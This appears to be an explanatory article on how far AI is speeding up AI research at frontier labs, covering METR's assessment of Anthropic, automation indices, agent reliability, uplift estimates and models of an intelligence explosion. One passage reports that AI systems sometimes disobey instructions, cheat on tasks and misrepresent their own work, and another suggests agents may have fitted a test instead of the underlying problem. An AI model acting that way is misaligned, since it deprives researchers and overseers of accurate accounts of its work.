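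OpenAI has found signs that agents help with running experiments as well as writing them. Several of its teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding the sessions. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI also has a lot more computers than it did in January 2025, so agents can't account for all of the increase.

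By mid-August, the median person in OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. One in ten used more than $7,000 worth. This usage shows that researchers find the agents useful enough to run all day. It is weaker evidence than a measured result, but harder to dismiss as the product of a test that makes AI look better than it is.

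### Judging the results

AI systems are good at checking results when someone has already specified the right result. A benchmark called CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper, and the model has to rerun the code and confirm that it gets the same results. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score fifteen months later. This skill is useful because researchers build on one another's work, but it is much easier than judging a new result, because the people who wrote the paper have already decided what to measure and why it matters.

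Claude also reviews code at Anthropic, where it now checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. When Anthropic ran this automated reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website, claude.ai. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of those bugs, so catching a third is a real contribution, though the reviewer would still have missed most of them.

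Other weaknesses are more serious. Chan and colleagues, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, write that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their own work. They add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced human researchers can complete in hours or days.

Misreporting is especially damaging in research. When an agent wrongly claims that an experiment worked, the error is harder to notice than a code crash and can carry over into later experiments. A laboratory that can't rely on an agent's account of its results needs a person, or at least a separate system, to check them.

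### Can AI complete a whole project?

In April 2026, Anthropic published what it calls the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from start to finish. It gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another.

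Scores on the problem ran from 0%, how well the weak supervisor would do on its own, to 100%, how well the strong model does when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers scored roughly 23% after about a week of work. The agents scored 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power.

The comparison is less lopsided than it looks. If the two researchers worked forty-hour weeks, the agents had about ten times as many hours. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, so the agents may have partly found methods that suited the test rather than the underlying problem. Even so, they designed every experiment themselves and did much better than the people on the same measure.

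An automated system has also written a complete research paper. According to Chan and colleagues, it generated ideas, ran the experiments and wrote up the results, and the paper passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops usually accept papers more readily than the main conference, so this shows that AI can produce acceptable, though not necessarily important, research.

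The agents in Anthropic's safety project also had a numerical score, so they could quickly see which ideas were working. Questions that only an expert can settle don't provide that kind of feedback during the work. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, makes a similar distinction in a September 2026 essay. He expects AI to far surpass people in fields such as formal mathematics and parts of programming, where a machine can produce unlimited practice material and check its answers almost perfectly without waiting for people or the physical world.

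### The laboratories' own totals

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which gives a single-number estimate of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works with no human involved.

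Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels. At level 3, AI collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, AI leads and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it would find a problem, work out a solution, build and test it, and put it into use, all by itself.

By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work, including that 26%, was at level 3 or above. None was at level 5.

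Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from internal records, including Slack messages. A model might overrate the contribution of another model from the same family, and written records may leave out help that a person gave in conversation. The sharp rise could also exaggerate the change in ability. If Claude was already close to leading many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have moved many of them from level 3 to level 4 within a few months. The steepness of the rise is therefore a poor guide to when Claude will reach level 5.

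OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set for September 2026. It means a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. OpenAI itself judged that it had met the goal. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

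The word "intern" fits OpenAI's own data fairly well. Over six months, a human intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The figure excludes failed tasks, even those where the agent got plenty of help.

OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where a workday is eight hours. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the humans' total working time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* warns that the number measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours solving the problem.

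Outsiders can't easily check any of these figures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, from the research organisation GovAI, argues that benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have really automated their research, and proposes that companies track things like how researchers divide their time. The closest thing to an audit so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic gave METR extensive access and left it free to share its main conclusions, but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people who have seen it can reasonably disagree.

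### How fifteen minutes and several days can both be right

Naam thinks OpenAI's data show how far AI still is from doing research alone. OpenAI's post has a chart that groups tasks by how long they would take a person, and he read the success rates from it. Even on tasks of less than 15 minutes, agents succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. He estimates that they succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 15 minutes. The figure for July was similar to the average for January to July.

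Fifteen minutes is far below what benchmarks would suggest. METR estimated that Mythos Preview could complete coding tasks of about three hours at the same 80% success rate. Naam estimated about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra, using Epoch AI's rule of thumb that every five points on its capabilities index roughly double the METR time horizon.

Naam concedes that the comparison isn't like for like, and the gap should be large for several reasons. A benchmark task comes with full instructions and a definite test of success, while a researcher at OpenAI may ask for something vague, inside a huge private codebase, and discover only later what they wanted. The chart also covers seven months, so it includes older models.

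How human help is counted probably matters too. Nobody can step in during a benchmark, so the model has the whole attempt to recover from its mistakes. At work, a researcher who sees an agent drifting will often correct it at once to save time. Naam's figure excludes such tasks from the successes, even if the agent would have finished them alone. OpenAI says that success rates generally rose between January and July. Both can be right if agents got better at finishing tasks with some help but stayed about as good at finishing them alone.

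An agent with a horizon of 15 minutes can still be useful for much longer tasks. If a four-hour task consists of sixteen 15-minute steps and the agent gets each one right 86% of the time, it will complete all sixteen without help only about 9% of the time. But on average it will get only about two steps wrong, so a researcher who checks in occasionally and corrects them can get the whole task done. OpenAI's claim that its agents do long tasks under human direction and Naam's claim that they are unreliable alone can therefore both be true.

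The training-code test avoids this problem because mistakes there have almost no consequences. If Claude writes a version that is slower or fails the checks, it sees the result immediately and goes back to the previous version. It can fail most of the time and still end up with code that runs 52 times as fast. The same model can therefore be far better than a person at one research task and unable to work unsupervised on another that a person would find easy.

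Anthropic's 76% success rate on open-ended tasks also seems to conflict with Naam's 15 minutes. The two companies have different models, tasks and judges, and part of the difference may come from what they count. Anthropic counts sessions in which Claude needed no correction. An engineer who gives one small instruction at a time can steer Claude through a difficult problem without correcting it.

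Naam's strongest point is that to run a research programme alone, an AI system would have to string together many tasks over weeks or months. In the simple calculation above, even an agent that got 99% of its 15-minute steps right would finish a forty-hour week without an error only about 20% of the time. Real agents can do better if they notice and fix their own mistakes, as Claude did when hunting for the faulty setting. In research, that means recognising that a result is wrong when no automatic check has failed, and human experts still do much of that work.

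## Has AI already sped up its own development?

AI has probably sped up its own development at Anthropic. METR concluded that in October 2026 the company was likely improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the company's use of AI was probably the main reason. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion applies only to Anthropic and to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a result that someone can check.

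METR had reasons to expect a smaller speed-up. Progress in AI has depended heavily on adding compute, and research has diminishing returns, so a marked speed-up would probably require a large increase in some other input. AI labour is the obvious candidate, now that agents write most of the code. But a laboratory that hands over most of its coding may still have to wait for the same training runs, so the amount of work AI does doesn't by itself show how fast the laboratory is progressing.

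### What METR could examine

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic showed them benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys of how much AI helped each team. METR didn't test the unreleased models itself, and it neither requested nor received access to them, as the commentator Markus Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

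METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Midway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

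The redactions are a much bigger limitation. Anthropic redacted a report of about 100 pages, removing key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that readers therefore have to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. Most of the METR staff on the project settled on "around twice", but they continued to disagree among themselves after seeing the internal data.

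The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that METR published only the argument it was allowed to make and that it has a stronger one. He may be right, but researchers at METR and Anthropic who saw the hidden evidence were unsure how to fit it together. It is safer to say only that this evidence contributes to METR's confidence and that outsiders cannot check it.

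### Two years of progress in one

The main published evidence is a benchmark comparison. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Even a steady rise on such an index means rapid growth in ability. Under Epoch AI's rule of thumb for converting index points into time horizons, if scores rise twice as fast, the time horizon doubles in half the time.

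METR included models that were never released to the public, and an important date for each was the day most Anthropic employees got access to it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 in the assessment. Their training ended in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, respectively. METR's figure is higher than one Anthropic had recently published because it includes these models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the technical documentation for the Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, without the newest internal models.

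These models also help show whether progress jumped once or sped up lastingly. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept rising at the old rate. A single jump raises the average rate of progress for a while but doesn't speed up progress in the following year. METR considered a lasting change more plausible in light of the newer internal models, though these cover only a few months.

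The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

An assumption about difficulty can make this much difference because an index of this kind has no natural unit. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index that it built from mathematics tests:

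$$P(\text{model } i \text{ answers question } j) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The probability depends on the gap between ability and difficulty. If an analyst assumes that the hardest questions are much harder than the rest, the models that solve them get much higher ability estimates, and recent progress looks fast. If the analyst assumes they are only a little harder, the same answers make progress look slower.

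If the figure were 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain, so the benchmark scores alone can't establish that Anthropic is moving twice as fast. METR also based its conclusion on the interviews and on evidence it could not publish.

Bot Mutiny also reports a result that lowers the estimate. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration since October 2025 was only 1.4 times. METR offered two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later rise look larger than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' scores misleading. The published material doesn't show which is right. Anthropic may also really have sped up more than other companies, since it may be using more capable AI in its research or using it more heavily.

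The 1.9 figure also depends on the earlier pace used for comparison, and METR acknowledged that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal pace would have been 25% faster than the one METR measured, the figure would fall to about 1.5 even with the same recent scores.

### What public models show

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had sped up, using only published results. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability, from a straight line to a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. It then tested each curve by fitting it to the earlier data and checking how well it predicted the later data, mainly over the following six months. This is a better test of acceleration than how well a curve fits past data, because a curve that bends sharply can always be made to fit the past.

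Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. A pair of straight lines fit all three best, one for "reasoning" models and one for the rest. Reasoning models, which became common after late 2024, write out a long series of steps before they answer. They started from a higher level than the older models and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI notes that several changes came at about the same time, including more training by trial and error and more computing power for each answer, so it doesn't attribute the faster progress to the written reasoning alone.

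The fourth measure, an index based on a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused on training models for those conditions. The index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest change would be hard to detect. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

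Its study shows that AI progress can accelerate for reasons that have little to do with AI doing the research. People developed the new training method, which sped up progress when AI systems were much weaker researchers than they are now.

Some of METR's doubling could be an after-effect of the same change. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so it includes months before reasoning models, which may have made it slow. Suppose a laboratory's progress followed a slow trend for the first half of that period and a trend two to three times as steep for the second. If it then stayed on the steep trend, it would appear to have accelerated by 1.3 to 1.5 times. The one-off jump between the two trends has the opposite effect, because it raises the baseline's average pace. Without the scores, it isn't possible to say which effect is larger.

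### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A laboratory might speed up because it trains on more chips, hires more people, finds a better method or gets more help from AI. METR is confident that it can rule out more training chips as the cause at Anthropic. Anthropic's training compute has been growing all along, so it could explain a faster pace only if it had grown faster than before. METR saw figures for each area of training and concluded that this was not the cause. Its conclusion does not cover whether Anthropic also gave its researchers more computers for experiments, which are a separate expense.

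The other causes are harder to separate. METR judged that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, when the scores began to rise faster. It thought AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, but called this subjective estimate substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

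The timing makes the 80% difficult to check even in principle. According to METR, the rise since October 2025 had mostly one set of causes at the start and mostly another a year later. The scores look like one steep trend throughout, so no one could tell from them alone when the main causes changed.

Staff did describe a plausible way for AI to speed up the research. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more of them with AI. People still lead this work. METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life" that suggested this might come soon.

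### Why a researcher can feel twelve times faster

In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff answered with little effort, by clicking an emoji. The polls also measure uplift, the gain in one person's output, not the speed of the whole laboratory.

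People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up even their own work. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers could use AI on some tasks but not others. METR researcher Thomas Kwa recalls in a July 2026 note that the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had actually made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes part of this to inexperience with the tools, which isn't a problem at Anthropic. The trial also used models from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to how AI affects developers' speed now, but it is still a good reason not to rely on people's own estimates of their speed.

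METR tried to repeat the exercise with newer tools, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes signs that they do speed developers up. But the method was becoming unreliable. Developers had come to expect so much from AI that some didn't want to risk having to work without it, and others kept back the tasks where they expected it to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put some people off. In its update of 24 February 2026, METR concluded that its measured effect was probably a lower bound and that it was likely missing the heaviest users of AI, so it turned to surveys. In its survey of May 2026, METR asked people how much more value they produced with AI, and Kwa reports that the typical answer was around 2 times.

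Kwa himself used a different kind of evidence, the amount of code. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Eight times the code isn't eight times the research, because researchers also think, read, plan experiments and talk to one another. Kwa's simplest model is a standard one from economics, in which the uplift U depends on the increase in code M and on β, the share of time that researchers used to spend coding:

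$$U = M^{\beta}$$

When they spend half their time coding, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This assumes that AI helps only with code and that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be.

Surprisingly, the answer hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, although nobody knows how well it can. Kwa worked out what an eightfold increase in code would imply in each case:

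| Can extra code replace other research work? | Coding speed per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| Well | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

In the first row, other work soon becomes the bottleneck, so researchers spend less time on code. They can produce 8 times as much code only if AI has made coding extremely fast, which frees most of their time for other work. In the last row, coding has become so worthwhile that researchers do little else, so much of the extra code comes from more hours spent coding. The two effects nearly cancel out when code output rises by a factor of about 7.4, which happens to be close to Anthropic's figure.

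The quality of the code is a more serious worry. AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If about half of Anthropic's extra code comes from using more lines for the same work, and if AI also helps less with the most important code, Kwa's estimate of the uplift falls to roughly 2. Researchers may also be writing programs of little value because they now take so little effort to write. Kwa settled on an uplift of around 2.5 from coding agents alone, and warned that some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

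A reader who replied to Kwa online objected that, in their experience, people could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often as they used to. If this is also true of AI research, much of the additional code doesn't speed up progress, even if it is well written.

Even if AI does make researchers faster, the laboratory as a whole speeds up by less, because research also needs compute. Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the laboratory's speed-up equals the speed-up of its labour to the power of 0.55, as long as compute stays the same. By this formula, a labour uplift of 2.8 makes the laboratory 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the laboratory's pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

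By the same formula, the 12-fold gain reported in the Slack polls would make Anthropic almost 4 times as fast, which is more than even the threefold speed-up that METR said would not surprise it. So part of the gap between 12 and 2 probably comes from the need for compute, and part from employees overestimating their own gain. The exponent is a rough guess, but any reasonable value would put the laboratory's speed-up well below 12.

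### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's threshold for this kind of acceleration is roughly two years of progress in one. In April 2026, when it documented Mythos Preview, it said the speed-up was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its overall pace. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it drew too much from a small staff survey. METR added that the argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI had taken over the research completely.

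Anthropic said publicly in August 2026 that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It still rated the risk from automated research as low, though *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), a blog commentary, notes that the company did so with less conviction than before because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

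METR compared this report with a private version. According to Brinsa, the private central estimate was just under 2, and Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low but called a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Less than 2" was literally correct, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3.

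METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion to the main assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but said those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went a little further after reading the main assessment, and said it looked as if Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

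Whether Anthropic has doubled its pace depends partly on whether only the speedup from AI counts. If the company is moving 1.9 times as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. The company would then be slightly short of the April 2026 wording, which requires the doubling to be sustained and attributable to AI. If the total pace counts, it has more or less doubled. The uncertainty in both figures is much larger than the difference between the two measures, so METR's "plausible" seems about right.

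Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its scaling policy, replied on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR is worried about. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks, including where it stands against its policy.

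His second reason is fair, since a description of what makes research faster would help others speed up their own. But it also means that the more AI speeds up Anthropic's work, the stronger the company's case for hiding the evidence. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month, which gives outsiders another reason to want figures they can check.

### Whether benchmark progress is research progress

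Naam disputes the kind of evidence METR's comparison depends on. He argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them, while real work is much messier. He cites data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that agents could finish 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's benchmark chart would suggest.

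He isn't directly answering METR's assessment of Anthropic, and he uses little or no data from the company because it hasn't published any as detailed as OpenAI's. His argument is also compatible with METR's main estimate, which is explicitly about well-specified tasks. But if he is right, a laboratory could double its pace on the index while its models become useful for open-ended research much more slowly. METR says the index's focus on checkable tasks is one reason it might have overestimated the acceleration.

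METR also lists reasons its estimate might be too low. Some growth rates seemed to have risen again very recently, and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world. A benchmark can miss progress when the best models already answer nearly everything on it. This problem is growing outside Anthropic too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR report from 20 November 2026, found that the research abilities of public models were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure.

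## How strong must the feedback be to sustain itself, and is it that strong?

AI can make a laboratory's progress much faster without making it continue to accelerate. Suppose AI tools double the amount of research a laboratory gets done and then stop getting more useful. Its algorithmic efficiency then doubles in six months instead of twelve. By then the laboratory has used up some of the easier ideas, so the next doubling might take twelve months, and the one after that twenty-four. A measurement of the first six months would correctly show that progress had doubled in pace, even though the speed-up did not sustain itself.

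The feedback can sustain itself only if each gain in efficiency raises research effort enough to make up for the harder problems that come next. A July note from METR (2026) focuses on whether the feedback is that strong.

### Diminishing returns to research

The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to describe the growth of technology in general. The rate of progress in it depends on how much research people do and on how much they already know. Ord writes it as:

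$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

For AI, A can stand for algorithmic efficiency and Ȧ for how fast it rises. L is research labour, and δ is each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplication, since twice as many researchers may produce less than twice as much if some of them do the same work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a team of constant size would raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. When β is above zero, that percentage shrinks as A rises, so keeping it constant requires a growing team.

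The best-known evidence that β is above zero comes from the economists Nick Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, whose figure for Moore's law Thorstad cites. According to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, they found that research effort kept rising in a variety of industries while the results did not. Cunningham and colleagues report similar evidence from studies of software and AI algorithms. With a constant number of human researchers, the growth rate would have fallen.

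But this doesn't show that the feedback is too weak, as Moore's law itself illustrates. Between 1971 and 2014, at one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Research effort grew 18-fold over the same period, which is just over four doublings. So each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of the transistor count. If the researchers had been programs whose number grew in step with the transistor count, effort would have grown about five times as fast as needed to keep a steady pace, and progress would have accelerated.

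The return to research, r, is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. In Jones's model, it equals λ/β. If research effort rises in proportion to efficiency, progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1, and ideas can be getting harder to find in either case. A rough calculation gives an r of about 5 for chips, but transistor count is a poor measure of anything that would help with research, and r may be very different for AI algorithms.

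### The same start with different returns

Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. If the compute needed to run an AI falls at the same rate as the compute needed to train one, doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort is proportional to efficiency. Suppose also that extra researchers never duplicate one another's work (λ = 1) and that the first doubling takes four months. Each doubling then takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before it.

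| Return to research (r) | First four doublings, in months | Time to become about 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 2.8, 2, 1.4 | 13 months |
| 1.2 | 4, 3.6, 3.2, 2.8 | 25 months |
| 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 40 months |
| 0.8 | 4, 4.8, 5.7, 6.7 | 8 years |
| 0.5 | 4, 8, 16, 32 | 341 years |

At r = 2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 13.7 months. No real laboratory could follow the formula that far. The tenth doubling would take about five days and the twentieth about four hours, but researchers, human or not, would still have to wait for chips to finish their calculations. There is presumably also a limit to how little computation a task can require. The formula could still describe the first year well, and by the end of that year efficiency would have risen about 68-fold.

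The threshold at r = 1 matters less at first than it might seem. The first four doublings take 16 months at r = 1 and about 13.6 months at r = 1.2, a difference that would be hard to see in noisy data. At r = 0.8, progress slows from the start, yet efficiency still improves a thousandfold in eight years. So even if the feedback can't sustain itself, progress may still be very fast for years, unless r is well below 1.

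Duplication changes the pace even when r stays the same. If λ is 0.5 instead of 1 and r is still 2, the doublings take 4, 3.4, 2.8 and 2.4 months, and the formula reaches infinity after 25 months instead of 13.7. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but it isn't enough to work out how fast. (Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent 1 + λ − β. His r and the one used here are above 1 in exactly the same cases, but they are otherwise different numbers. The top row of the table is 1.5 in his notation.)

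In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord analyzes the mathematics of growth and doesn't estimate r himself. He argues that models like this one make growth towards infinity look easier than it is, because they leave out the time it takes to get from one improved system to the next, which he calls the generation time. If every round of improvement takes at least a month, at most twelve rounds fit into a year, and twelve finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. Growth can reach infinity only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Ord expects that faster-than-exponential growth would probably end when the rounds can't get any shorter.

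He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without heading for infinity at any date. One example is

$$\dot{A} = A \log A$$

in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of A. If A starts at 2 and the first doubling takes four months, the first ten doublings take about 14 months, almost the same as in the top row of the table. But the thousandth doubling comes only after about 40 months, and there is always room for more. Nobody could tell these two futures apart from the first year of data, so a curve that fits recent progress well is weak evidence about where the progress will end.

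Feedback of this kind has produced acceleration before. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that over the past million years the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, and better technology could support more people. The curve that predicted an infinite population in 2026 was of this type and fitted very well until the growth rate began to fall.

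### Would full automation be enough?

The outcome in the example above depends on r, which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to estimate in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They argue that AI progress would become much faster once AI did all the research, then consider separately whether it would keep accelerating. They compare how fast software improved in several areas of machine learning and computer science with how fast the number of human researchers grew. They conclude that software probably improved faster than research effort grew, so r is probably above 1 and full automation could set off an acceleration with no extra chips.

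This method's weak point is that it uses the number of researchers to represent all research effort, although researchers also need computing power for experiments. If computing power grew faster than the number of researchers, total effort grew faster than Eth and Davidson assume, and r is lower than they think. Adding researchers may also be useless without adding computing power, and vice versa. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), point out that the feedback wouldn't sustain itself if thinking can't substitute for experiments.

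Cunningham and colleagues count both staff and computing power as research effort. They cite estimates that the staff of leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, and they settle on a threefold yearly increase in research effort. If the growth rates are steady, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. They list several published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves, which give very different values of r. Some of these estimates cover only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, and others cover the whole training process.

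| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | r if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All of training | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All of training | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues use the threefold estimate, which puts r at exactly 1. But the range from 0.4 to 2.1 is wider than the one in the worked example, which was enough to separate a thousandfold gain in 13 months from one that took centuries. We can't tell from published data whether full automation would be enough to sustain the feedback. A confident yes or no depends mostly on which row of the table someone picks.

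Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously eventually, but doubts that this would lead to a runaway without a major conceptual breakthrough, because the returns would still diminish. In his October 2026 follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he questions the assumption that a million copies of an AI are worth a million researchers. In the experiments he reviews, extra agents solved many problems faster, but on harder problems the gains from adding agents shrank very quickly and may have stopped.

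In Jones's model, this amounts to a low λ. If β is 0.5, lowering λ from 1 to 0.4 lowers r from 2 to 0.8. Estimates of r from past growth already include the effect of human researchers duplicating one another's work, so Naam's point lowers r only if AI copies do it more. They might, since copies of one model tend to have similar ideas. But a laboratory has many separate problems to work on, and Naam finds that extra agents help with that kind of work.

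The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas (2026) measure research effort by spending rather than by number of people. They find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress costs more than the last, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely than if the cost per unit were constant. But a rising cost shows only that β is above zero, as it was for chips, and an explosion depends on how β compares with λ.

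### Where the loop stands while people still do much of the work

Cunningham and colleagues have a condition that also works before full automation. Progress in algorithmic efficiency sustains its own acceleration when

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The last factor is the percentage by which AI capability rises when efficiency rises by 1%. The middle factor is the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by 1%. The product of all three gives the size of a gain after one pass around the loop, relative to its original size, so the gain grows only if the product exceeds 1. In the worked example, research effort rose by the same percentage as efficiency, so the last two factors multiplied to 1 and the full product equaled r.

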